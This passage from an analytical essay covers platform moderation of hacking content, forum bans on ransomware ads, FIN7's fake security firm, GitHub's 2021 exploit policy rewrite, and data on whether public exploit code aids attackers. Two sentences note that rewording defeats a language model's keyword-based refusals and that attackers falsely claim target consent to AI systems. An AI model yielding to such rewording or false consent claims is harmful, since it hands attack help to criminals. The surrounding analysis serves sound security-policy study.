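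YouTube has continued to make mistakes since the wording changed. The Daily Swig reported that YouTube had suspended the channel of Katie Paxton-Fear, a university lecturer who teaches ethical hacking, without any of the usual strikes, and restored it the same day after she appealed. She had some sympathy with YouTube because automated systems struggle to tell lessons like hers from guides to stalking or stealing accounts, and she suggested training human reviewers to tell them apart. Belanger (2025), in *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials*, described new complaints about technical videos that YouTube had allowed for years and suddenly labelled dangerous. YouTube denied that automation was responsible.

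TikTok seemed to remove hacking videos because of single words. In Vice's *TikTok Is Removing Educational Hacking Videos* (2021), one creator said he avoided "hack", "hacking" and "hacker" to keep his videos up. He also called a radio device, the HackRF Portapack H2, just "Portapack H2", because he believed the full name was enough to get a video removed. He inferred this from what TikTok took down, not from a published rule. If he was right, the filter did very little, since he could show the same device under another name. Users can get around a language model's word-based refusals in the same way, by rewording the request.

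### Ransomware advertising after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline shut down for six days. Gangs like DarkSide worked with affiliates, who broke into a victim's network, used the gang's ransomware and took a share of the payment. The gangs recruited many affiliates through advertisements on two Russian-language forums, XSS and Exploit. DarkSide had advertised on XSS.

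XSS acted first, on 13 May, when its administrator banned "ransomware sales, ransomware rental and ransomware affiliate programs", in a translation quoted by CyberScoop's *Russian cybercrime forum XSS claims to ban ransomware following Colonial Pipeline hack*. According to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021), he complained that ransomware had gathered "a critical mass of nonsense, bullshit, hype, noise" and said the forum's real purpose was knowledge. Exploit banned ransomware ads the next day. Its administrators explained that indiscriminate attacks drew "a lot of attention", according to *Ransomware ads now also banned on Exploit cybercrime forum* (2021). RaidForums, where newer gangs built a reputation before moving to the bigger sites, banned the ads a few hours later.

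The XSS administrator's motive looks much like LaBrocca's, and so does the main part of the rule, which banned a service sold for use against victims. But the administrator also promised to delete every post that mentioned ransomware. Read literally, that would include warnings about a gang and questions about recovering locked files, as well as the gang's own advertisements.

The gangs' reactions varied with their size. DarkSide announced it was closing after losing control of its servers and its partners' money, Krebs on Security (2021) reported. Within minutes of the XSS announcement, REvil, another large gang, said it would leave the forum and then go "private", working with existing partners and people they recommended. Avaddon announced the same plan. Two smaller gangs, Ako and Everest, appeared to shut down. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* suggested they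 did so because they lacked an established set of partners.

XSS and Exploit still hosted people selling access to hacked networks, and the gangs could still contact them by private message. The Record concluded that the bans had only pushed the gangs further out of sight. By July, a newer gang called AvosLocker was recruiting despite the bans, and Flashpoint still considered Exploit the leading place for ransomware advertising. The bans probably mattered most to gangs without contacts, much as the closure on Hack Forums mattered most to casual customers. This is a guess, because there is no count of ransomware attacks comparable to the one for booters.

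### Bastion Secure

Criminals could also recruit outside the forums by posing as a legitimate company. In 2021, a company called Bastion Secure, which claimed to offer penetration testing to companies and public bodies around the world, advertised on Russian and Ukrainian job sites for programmers, system administrators and reverse engineers (people who work out how finished software operates). Gemini Advisory, a division of the security company Recorded Future, found that Bastion Secure was a front for FIN7, a criminal group that had stolen more than 20 million payment card records.

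Gemini's evidence came from someone who had applied for a job at the company, and Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* describes the hiring process in detail. The company's website was largely a copy of a real security firm's. A recruiter interviewed the applicant by text message, then asked them to sign a contract and a non-disclosure agreement. The practice tasks were typical of the job, and the company offered training with tools that a genuine security tester might use.

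The first real assignment was to collect information about a "client company" and its network, including where it kept its backups. Bastion Secure supplied the access but no legal documents explaining it. It required tools that avoided detection and threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software. Gemini identified the software Bastion Secure supplied as disguised versions of two tools that researchers already associated with FIN7, and concluded that the work matched preparation for a ransomware attack.

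The forum bans probably did not cause this scheme. FIN7 had already used a fake security company called Combi Security, which the US Department of Justice exposed in 2018. Gemini says the scheme saved FIN7 money, because Bastion Secure offered $800 to $1,200 a month, whereas a knowing accomplice would expect a share of ransoms worth millions. The scheme may still be linked to the Colonial Pipeline attack. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* attributes DarkSide to Carbon Spider, which Gemini lists as another name for FIN7, although security companies don't all agree on who belongs to the group.

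Booter operators had called their attacks stress tests for years, and attackers would later tell AI systems that their targets had agreed to testing. Bastion Secure went further by deceiving its own recruits, so an employee could ask a colleague for help with a penetration test and believe the target had agreed to it.

Bastion Secure's job advertisements asked for ordinary technical skills, so deleting every post with the word "ransomware" would have missed them. Banning penetration testing as a topic would have caught the company and every honest firm too. A ban on attacks against people who haven't agreed to them fits Bastion Secure exactly, but a job site could apply it only by checking with the supposed clients. The applicant was in a better position to notice, having received access to another company's network without any sign that it had agreed.

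## GitHub's 2021 removal of an Exchange exploit and the rewriting of its rule

In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. Because Microsoft also owns GitHub, many researchers suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company. In May, while the forums XSS and Exploit were banning ransomware advertisements, GitHub was halfway through rewriting its own rule on exploits and malware. It adopted the new rule in June, and that rule was still in force in 2026 with almost no change in wording.

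### From the patch to the removal

Microsoft told KrebsOnSecurity (2021) that it first heard about the Exchange flaws in early January. Hafnium, which Microsoft believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been using them since about then to read organisations' mail. On 2 March, Microsoft (2021) announced four flaws, which researchers call ProxyLogon, and released patches for them. It described the attacks so far as "limited and targeted".

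The day after the patches came out, many more groups began scanning for Exchange servers and breaking into them in bulk, according to ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows*. The security company counted more than ten groups and found attackers' programs on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. It thought at least four of the groups had an exploit before the patches existed, so they cannot have built it by studying Microsoft's fix.

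Meanwhile, server owners were patching unusually fast. Palo Alto Networks' *How Quickly Are We Patching Microsoft Exchange Servers?* (2021) put the number of unpatched servers at 125,000 on 8 March and 80,000 on 11 March. Microsoft's *Protecting on premises Exchange servers against recent attacks* (2021) cited another company's scans, which found about 82,000 servers still to be updated by 12 March. A Dutch non-profit found only 46,000. By any of these counts, tens of thousands of organisations were still exposed.

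On Wednesday 10 March, Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, published a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws. Most of the supposed ProxyLogon exploits already posted there were jokes or did not work, but three researchers confirmed to The Record that Jang's was real (*PoC released for Microsoft Exchange ProxyLogon vulnerabilities*). Jang had broken the code on purpose, "just for trolling the reader", according to a remark quoted in Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole* (2021). Two of the researchers told The Record that it needed only easy changes, so the faults could hardly have stopped a competent attacker.

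GitHub took the code down about six hours later and told Jang by e-mail. The next day, in Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*, a GitHub spokesperson acknowledged that PoCs have educational and research value, but said the company had disabled this one after reports that it contained code for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, the company also said that the code broke its policy against "active" exploits.

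Microsoft patched the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021, eight days before Jang posted his exploit, as Dark Reading made clear at the time. Neither GitHub's statement nor the summary in *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (The Hacker News, June 2021) mentions the patch, so a reader of either could easily conclude that Jang had published a zero-day.

### The dispute over the removal

Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, wrote that he was speechless that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code "against their own product" when the flaw had "already been patched". According to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), a copy of an Ars Technica report, other critics accused GitHub of a double standard because it left up proof-of-concept exploits for patched flaws in other companies' software. Some promised to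 remove their own work from the site.

Marcus Hutchins, who had objected to YouTube's ban on hacking lessons two years earlier, sided with the platform this time. He said he had seen GitHub remove malicious code aimed at other companies' products, and he doubted that Microsoft had played any part. Neither he nor the critics named a comparable case in the report. Microsoft declined to comment. GitHub cited only "reports" without saying who had made them, while The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) stated that Microsoft's own security team had intervened and removed the code. The charge of favouritism is therefore unproved, but GitHub did little to answer it.

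Critics also complained that the removal hurt defenders. The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that defenders lost the chance to study the exploit while attackers passed it around on underground forums. Tavis Ormandy, of Google's vulnerability research group Project Zero, regretted that researchers cannot share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can push organisations to install a patch. Jang gave the same reason for publishing.

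The argument for removal was that many servers were still unpatched. Hutchins told Kennedy that there were more than 50,000 of them and that releasing a complete, ready-to-use attack was reckless and not research. Malwarebytes had some sympathy with the removal for the same reason. Matt Graeber, of the security company Red Canary, wanted researchers to study such exploits privately and publish advice on defence instead. Other analysts replied to Moussouris that small organisations may lack the staff to patch quickly, even if they are frightened.

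The removal probably did not delay new attackers much, because the code had been public for hours and stayed available on archive sites. More than ten groups already had an exploit, so the removal could have mattered only for attackers who had none and did not find a copy. Even a short delay to those attackers could have protected a lot of people, since owners patched about 15,000 servers a day between 8 and 11 March, according to Palo Alto's figures. The archived copies also weaken Tenable's complaint, because defenders could find them too, although a busy engineer is less likely to look for one than a criminal is.

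Jang was less upset than his supporters and told Vice that "it's ok to take down the Proof of Concept". GitHub later allowed him and others to upload the code again, according to The Record.

### The old ban and the April draft

GitHub removed the exploit under a policy banning any content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". The policy also banned using the site to deliver exploits, for instance as part of a command-and-control system, which attackers use to send instructions to machines they have taken over.

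The policy's meaning depended on the word "active", which GitHub had not defined. Some people thought the policy banned every exploit on the site and that GitHub didn't enforce it. Others thought it covered only files that would infect someone who opened a GitHub page or downloaded a project. GitHub's explanation in March fits neither reading. GitHub treated Jang's code as active because attackers were exploiting the same vulnerability, although nobody had reported that they were using his file.

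On 29 April, GitHub proposed new wording and invited comments until 1 June. Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, described the aim as separating "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research" in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021). The proposal was a pull request, a suggested change to files that others can discuss line by line. Writing for GitHub, vollmera (2021) opened it as number 397 in the company's public policy project.

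The draft applied the word "active" to the attack instead of the code, banning malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". The accompanying guidelines said that GitHub would generally leave up exploits for research into known vulnerabilities, but might restrict one that still posed a risk if GitHub was receiving abuse reports and "maintainers are working toward resolution". Authors were to describe any harmful content in a notice and name a security contact.

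Hanley insisted that GitHub was clarifying its policy, not changing it. Yet the passage about remaining risk would have fitted the March removal better than the old ban did, because there had been reports about Jang's code and many servers were still at risk. The draft also did not make clear whether the maintainers it mentioned were the people running the exploit's project or the vendor of the vulnerable product. If it meant the vendor, a company could argue for taking down exploits against its own software for as long as it was working on a fix.

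### Objections and revisions in pull request 397

Most people who commented in the first days disliked the draft. Jason Lang, a consultant at TrustedSec, wrote that GitHub was making itself the police of what counts as "causing harm", which one person might take to mean a single proof-of-concept exploit and another all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security called the wording about active attacks "a vague catchall". He added that he would technically be in violation because intruders had automated the download of his code during attacks. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* identified both men.

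Other commenters tested the draft with examples. They asked whose harm would count when an exploit kit that would ruin a coffee shop with online ordering might hardly affect a bank. They also asked whether some viruses from the 1990s counted as active attacks because they still infect old industrial machines.

Three other objections recurred. The draft did not make clear what a complainant had to prove, or whether GitHub would show the author its evidence. Some researchers publish anonymously because a vendor might sue them, and a named contact would help the vendor's lawyers identify them. The draft also did not say whether GitHub would restore a file on its own once an attack had died down or only if the author asked.

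Hanley conceded that the attempt at clarity had "fallen short" and that the language on harm was too broad. He wrote that dual-use projects were welcome, that the contact was requested but not required, and that GitHub did not aim to dictate how people disclose vulnerabilities. He added that "we do not intend or want to adjudicate intent". SC Media's *Researchers sound the alarm after GitHub floats stricter policies* also recorded his reply.

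GitHub published its first revision on 3 May. The new guidelines allowed dual-use content and presumed that its authors meant well. GitHub would restrict such content only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring a login. A few days earlier, a commenter had similarly suggested slowing downloads or requiring a login when malware was fetching files from a project. GitHub could still remove a file completely if its owner had posted it as part of an attack. Tenable called the revisions a good start but wanted GitHub to give up every power to restrict dual-use content.

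The second revision, on 20 May, defined what counted as harm. It also moved the examples of forbidden conduct, such as running command-and-control servers, from the guidelines back into the binding policy, and narrowed the cases in which GitHub might restrict dual-use content. Commenters responded well to this version. One who had accused GitHub in April of becoming "the arbiter of what is good and bad" now thought the company had "somewhat extinguished a fire". GitHub merged the pull request on 4 June, putting the new text into effect, and announced the change the same day in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*.

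In the final text, GitHub fully met the objection about anonymity and mostly met the one about vague harm. It promised to keep restrictions temporary "where feasible" but did not commit to restoring files automatically. It did not meet the objection about proof. The rule sets no standard of evidence and does not commit GitHub to showing an author the reports or publishing figures on removals, as another commenter had asked.

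GitHub also did not adopt some proposals for quite different rules. One commenter wanted to allow a basic PoC as soon as a patch came out but hold back ready-to-use versions, such as Metasploit modules, for 30 days. Another wanted to remove the ban on publishing malware and exploits and forbid only the use of GitHub's servers in attacks. The June rule is closer to the second proposal.

### Metasploit, mimikatz and malware samples under the three texts

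| | Ban in force in March 2021 | April draft | June rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | "Active" malware and exploits | Malware and exploits | Any content |
| Link to an attack | None, unless "active" implies one | "In support of" ongoing, active attacks | Direct support of unlawful, active attacks or malware campaigns |
| Harm | No requirement | "Harm", without a definition | Technical harm, with a definition |
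| Earlier legitimate purpose | No exemption | No exemption in the ban, some protection in the guidelines | Exemption for content with a dual-use purpose before the abuse |
| Command-and-control servers | In the ban | In the guidelines only | In the ban, as an example |

Metasploit contains many working exploits, so a literal reader of the old ban could have concluded that it was not allowed on GitHub. Hanley admitted that the old wording could seem hostile to such projects. The April draft would have created a different problem, because it did not settle whether "in support of" referred to a tool's usefulness in an attack or to its developers' intent. Metasploit would have been safe if the phrase referred to intent, but not if it referred to usefulness, since criminals use Metasploit all the time.

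The draft would have been an even bigger problem for mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers. A commenter in the thread noted that mimikatz had been instrumental in fixing how Windows handles passwords and that "basically every attacker" used it. Under the old ban, its supporters could argue that it was neither malware nor an exploit, strictly speaking. The April wording gave GitHub reason to consider how attackers used a tool, and they clearly used mimikatz in attacks. Because mimikatz targets a Microsoft product, removing it would also have revived the suspicions raised in March.

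Malware-sample collections raise a different problem because they hold the actual programs that criminals use, which defenders study to write detection rules. The old ban applied to them most directly, although a collector could argue that stored malware is not "active". The collector could have argued the same under the April draft, since a stored copy does not contribute to an attack. But a reviewer who found the same program in a collection and in an ongoing ransomware campaign might well have disagreed.

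The June rule clearly allows all three, because each had a use in testing or research before anyone abused it. GitHub can still restrict access to parts of them in an emergency. If a gang's software began downloading a malware sample directly from a collection, GitHub could put that sample behind a login without treating the collection as a violation.

### How the June rule works

GitHub's rule now forbids content that "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns that are causing technical harms", and it no longer lists exploit code in itself as forbidden material. Its examples are delivering malicious programs from GitHub, organising denial-of-service attacks and managing command-and-control servers, all of which use GitHub's own service as part of the attack.

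GitHub defines technical harm as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. This is much more precise than "harm", but it may not cover data theft. Hafnium aimed to read and copy mail, which need not delete anything or interrupt a server. Such theft counts as technical harm only if "data loss" includes the copying of data that the owner still has. Security people often use the phrase that way, but GitHub has not said whether it does.

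Content is exempt if it had a dual-use purpose before the abuse, even an "implicit" one that the author never declared. Hanley's example of a violation was a project created to deliver malware into a particular victim's systems. One participant in the thread, who stressed that this was a personal reading, thought that telling people about a vulnerability was itself a dual-use purpose. On that reading, even a working zero-day exploit is acceptable as full disclosure unless its author posted it to support an attack.

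The timing matters because criminals eventually get hold of almost any tool, and its author can't prevent that. But it also means a criminal could upload a tool with a notice about research and start using it a week later. The Record had described the same weakness under the old policy, when anyone could label malware as security research and expect GitHub to leave it alone. GitHub therefore still has to judge purpose in some cases, despite what Hanley wrote about intent, and it starts by presuming that the author has good intentions.

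GitHub can restrict dual-use content without finding that anyone broke the rule. It reserves this step for very widespread abuse in which an attack uses the site as a content delivery network, meaning that the attackers' software fetches its parts from GitHub. Microsoft's notice of 2 March included a small example of such use. Hafnium had downloaded an open-source networking tool from GitHub during its break-ins, though one group fetching one tool would probably not count as very widespread abuse.

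GitHub removes such content completely only where it cannot require a login, as with a gist, a snippet of code that a user shares without setting up a full project. Jang's PoC was a gist. If attackers' software had been downloading it in large numbers, GitHub could have removed it under the new rule too. But the reason GitHub gave in March, that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability, would no longer be enough. It would not be enough in the mail-server researcher's case either. The gang copied her PoC into its own software, so GitHub would have no grounds to act against her page unless that software kept downloading the file from it.

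Restrictions apply to "that specific instance" of the content, and GitHub says they are not meant to permanently purge the code or its copies from the site. This makes sense if the aim is to break an attack whose software looks for a file at a fixed address. The attacker can switch to another copy, but must first notice the problem and change the software. Restricting one copy does not stop people from reading the code in another, which largely answers the complaint that removals deprive defenders of it.

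GitHub says it will contact the owners of a restricted project "where possible". The appeals process already existed, but the June text was the first version of the exploit rule to mention it. The optional notice and contact address are meant to let someone with a complaint settle it with the author before reporting the project to GitHub. An author can stay anonymous by asking people to post their concerns on the project's page.

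These rules do not bind GitHub very tightly. Its guidelines have always been subject to its terms of service, and under its current policies it keeps full discretion over how to respond to a violation and promises to resolve disputes in favour of "protecting users as a whole". In its current guidelines, however, GitHub aims to restrict as little legitimate content as possible. It also distinguishes between how people are using code on the platform and what else the code could be used for, which is a more general version of the idea behind the June rule.

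### The exception for npm

The rule ends with a sentence on npm, the package registry, which GitHub does not regard as a place for research. GitHub does not explain there what this means for researchers. Someone in the thread asked whether it would rule out work on dependency confusion, which tricks a company's tools into installing an outsider's package in place of a private one with the same name. Researchers can hardly demonstrate the technique without publishing a package.

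According to the reply written on GitHub's behalf and preserved in vollmera's pull request, GitHub would actively remove such packages to protect the people who install them. It would also remove typosquatting packages, whose names are likely misspellings of popular ones. Researchers should not expect to keep either kind up "for any prolonged time". GitHub does not presume good intentions here as it does for a project page, or at least the presumption does not prevent removal, because someone who installs the package by accident faces the same risk whoever wrote it.

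As an alternative for researchers, GitHub planned to extend its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws privately, to npm's core infrastructure within a few months.

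## Whether public exploit code helps attackers or defenders more

The dispute over Nguyen Jang's Exchange exploit was partly about whether public exploit code makes organisations patch or puts unpatched servers in more danger. Researchers have found that attackers use flaws with public exploits far more often than other flaws, which fits the case for removing such code. But nobody has shown how many of those attacks happened because someone published the code, or how many attacks defenders prevented by using it.

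### How many flaws get a public exploit

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 vulnerabilities against two common exploit repositories over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1% of vulnerabilities had one within a year. Exploits usually appeared quickly, with a median of two days, but some very late ones raised the mean to 91 days.

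Householder and colleagues measured only how much exploit code is public; they did not study attacks. The share of vulnerabilities with public exploit code depends on the period and sources studied. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, which went back to 1999, put it at 23%.

The 4.1% figure is now out of date. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities from 2025 alone, more than three times as many as Householder and colleagues found in six years, though the two counts use different sources and are not strictly comparable. VulnCheck also links much of the recent growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which don't work, so the number of published exploits is now a worse guide to what an attacker can use.

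### The Kenna and Cyentia comparisons

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) has the most useful figures for critics of publishing exploit code. Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide what to patch first, paid for the research and supplied the dataset. The Cyentia Institute, a data-science firm, did the analysis. The study covered almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, using patching records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data partly from the security company Fortinet.

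Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of these vulnerabilities, and attackers used 3.7% of them. Both were true of 1.3%. Attackers therefore used 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and about 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Among the vulnerabilities attackers used, those with public code had almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. But nearly two thirds of the vulnerabilities attackers used had no known public exploit.

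Cyentia also compared exploits published before the patch with exploits published after it. When the exploit came first, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. (A smaller analysis the year before had put the shift at 47 days.) Cyentia then tested two ways in which early publication might still help defenders:

- If it hurried administrators, they would fix the flaw sooner. They took an average of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did.
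- If it helped security companies to write detection rules, the rules would appear sooner. They tended to appear later.

Cyentia concluded that publishing an exploit before the patch helps attackers, and suspected that publishing one at all does too.

The 98-day figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cyentia counted from the release of the patch. An exploit can precede a patch because the researcher hurried or because the vendor was slow. A slow vendor also makes attacks fall earlier relative to the patch, even if the exploit had no effect on them. The ten-day delay in patching has a similar problem, because Cyentia counted it from the publication of the vulnerability, when some organisations in the exploit-first group presumably had no patch to install.

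This comparison also doesn't settle the argument about Jang. He published his exploit eight days after Microsoft's patch, which puts it in the group that Cyentia found better for defenders. But testing his claim that a public exploit makes people patch would require comparing how quickly people installed patches for flaws with public exploits and for flaws without them, and Cyentia did not report that comparison. It recommended a longer wait between patch and exploit because many organisations install patches late.

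### An example of confounding

The eight-to-one ratio does not measure how much publication adds to the danger. An easily exploited flaw in a popular product attracts both researchers, who publish exploits for it, and criminals, who attack it. Public code and attacks will then occur together even if neither causes the other, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 serious flaws and 9,000 minor ones, and researchers publish exploits for 500 of each. Attackers use 20% of the serious flaws and 1% of the minor ones, whether or not an exploit is public.

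| | Flaws | Flaws attackers use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, with public code | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Serious, without | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Minor, with public code | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Minor, without | 8,500 | 85 | 1% |
| All with public code | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |
| All without | 9,000 | 185 | 2.1% |

Attackers are five times as likely to use a flaw with public exploit code as one without it, but publishing the code had no effect on which flaws they used. The difference arises because attackers are more likely to use serious flaws, and half of the flaws with public code are serious, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest.

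Now suppose that publication doubles the chance of an attack, to 40% for serious flaws and 2% for minor ones. Attackers then use 210 of the 1,000 flaws with public code, and the overall ratio rises to about ten, which is five times the actual effect of publication. If publication raised the chance of an attack by only 50%, the ratio would be nearly eight, close to the one in Kenna's data. A different mix of flaws could produce the same ratio with a much larger effect, or with none.

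"Serious" in this example doesn't mean a high official severity score. Householder and colleagues found that a higher score made a public exploit only slightly more likely, while the type of flaw mattered much more. Attackers don't seem to follow the scores closely either. In *From Disclosure to Exploitation*, Al Alsadi (2025) studied malware for routers, cameras and similar devices, and found that attackers preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, affected widely used devices and were hard to patch. A fair comparison would have to match flaws on features like these.

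When Cyentia looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, the difference in attack activity between flaws with and without public exploit code grew from 15 times to nearly 30. The type of flaw therefore can't explain the whole difference, which is some evidence that publication has a real effect. But the affected products may still have differed in popularity. Detection also complicates the comparison, because a security device may miss attacks on a flaw if nobody has written a rule to detect them, and public code can make that rule easier to write.

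The bias could also run the other way. Al Alsadi interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept and found that their ethical views and dealings with vendors influenced what they published. If such people hold back the exploits they consider most dangerous, a simple comparison will make publication look safer than it is.

### Whether the code or the attack comes first

Attacks can also lead to publication, since researchers are interested in what criminals use. Attacks on the Exchange flaws, for instance, began well before Jang published anything.

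The best evidence on whether attacks begin before or after an exploit is public comes from *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023). Pauley, Barford and McDaniel kept about 300 decoy servers running on Amazon's cloud from March 2021 to March 2023, constantly changed their addresses, and recorded what strangers sent them. They identified 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published vulnerabilities. An exploit was public before the first attempt for only 39% of the vulnerabilities, but 95% of all attempts came after an exploit was public.

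Both sides can cite this study. The first attackers usually attacked without public code, as at least some of the groups targeting Exchange did, but most attacks came later, when anyone could get an exploit. By then, attackers could also read the vendor's advisory and study the patch. Attempts also continue for months or years, so most would come after almost any event early in a flaw's history. The 95% figure is therefore consistent with publication having either a large or a small effect.

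The 63 vulnerabilities were mostly severe, and the decoys recorded only attacks over the internet on cloud addresses. A careful attack on one company would not have reached the decoys, so attackers may have used some flaws earlier than the study suggests.

Attackers can be much slower to exploit flaws in household and office devices. Across more than 17,000 malware samples, Al Alsadi found an average of 29 months between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. She warns that public exploit code alone rarely guarantees either an attack or a patch. Such code can make an attack easier once criminals have decided a flaw is worth exploiting.

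### The argument about offensive tools

In 2019 and 2020, security people argued about offensive security tools, a broader category that includes exploits as well as code for moving through a network or hiding on a machine. Critics, many of whom worked in defence, said that free tools equip attackers and save them the work of writing their own. Supporters said that the tools teach defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and help newcomers enter an understaffed profession.

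Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, thought both sides had very little evidence. In *VB2020 - Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020), he described a program that compiled dozens of public code libraries in many variants and searched Intezer's database for malware that shared code fragments with them. He added other companies' reports on particular groups. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), he covered 129 open-source tools, and their users ranged from low-level malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-sponsored groups.

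The critics were therefore right that capable attackers use public tools, but Litvak's map does not show how much the tools helped. Without them, a state-sponsored group might have written its own library within a week, while a gang with no programmer might have given up, and the map counts both as users. It also cannot show what share of attacks depended on public code, because it was built by searching for public code.

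Litvak was more interested in how defenders could use the same libraries. He turned fragments of them into YARA signatures, which are patterns for recognising malware, and reported in *The OST map* that these exposed real campaigns nobody had detected. Attackers save time by using a public library, but their malware then contains code that defenders can search for.

### What defenders get from public code

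Pauley and colleagues' data only partly support the benefit that supporters of publication mention most, which is that exploit code helps defenders write detection rules. Large vendors evidently don't have to wait for a public exploit. Cisco's rules for recognising an attack were available before the public exploit for 74% of the 63 vulnerabilities, and the rule writers often needed less than ten days from the first public information about a flaw. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, likewise observed that most security vendors start on a rule when the vulnerability's CVE entry appears.

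Their first rule may not be good enough, though. After the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, attackers soon found variants that the early rules missed, and Cisco had to release more rules. Cisco's non-commercial users also receive its rules 30 days late, and half of the attempts that no rule would have stopped came in the first 30 days after disclosure. A small organisation without a subscription therefore has more reason than a large vendor to want the exploit itself.

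Pauley and colleagues recommend telling rule writers about a flaw before it becomes public. They estimate that a rule would then be in place before the first attack for 65% of flaws, up from a little over half. This would protect the vendors' customers without a public exploit, but an engineer who writes rules for a bank's own systems would probably not get the early notice.

Public exploits also help organisations decide what to patch first. They need this help because there are so many flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws reached 10,740 in August 2026. Google knew of only 141 flaws that had been both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of that year. An administrator who knows that attackers are eight times as likely to use a flaw with a public exploit should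 patch it sooner, whether or not publishing the exploit causes the attacks.

Public exploit code can also give defenders early warning. runZero's *KEVology*, a study of the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, found that widely available exploit tools for a flaw often existed days, weeks or even years before it entered the catalogue. But this warning is becoming less reliable as people publish AI-written exploits that don't work and fakes that infect whoever runs them.

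Testing is the hardest benefit to measure. Penetration testers run public exploits every day, and some of the holes they find would otherwise have let an intruder in, but none of these studies estimates how many. Fortinet or a decoy server can count attacks that happen, but not those that testers prevented. The evidence therefore makes publishing exploit code look worse than it is, though it is impossible to say by how much.

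### How quickly attackers moved in 2025 and 2026

Attackers moved more slowly in the older studies. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which followed 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019, found that organisations fixed half of their vulnerable machines about a month after a patch, while attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of their peak activity. On those figures, most defenders had time to wait for a scheduled update.

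Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means exploitation began before the patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used long before a patch can pull the average down far, so it does not describe the typical flaw. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

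VulnCheck's counts are less dramatic. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggests that this drop does not reflect a rush to attack new flaws.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
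|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The share of flaws that attackers used within a month hardly changed, at 38% and 39%. The median fell because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. Within that first month, exploitation shifted from the day of publication to the weeks after it, when a public exploit or a patch could have helped. One half-year is too short to call this a trend. The top row is also not a count of zero-days, because some vendors announce a flaw before its CVE entry appears, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

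*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a much more alarming finding from CrowdStrike, that attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and one of them within 35 minutes. The 91% cannot be true of all such vulnerabilities unless exploitation has become far more common since Kenna's data, in which attackers only ever exploited a fifth of them. More likely, CrowdStrike counted only vulnerabilities that it already knew attackers had exploited. Still, an organisation could hardly have responded to a new exploit within 35 minutes.

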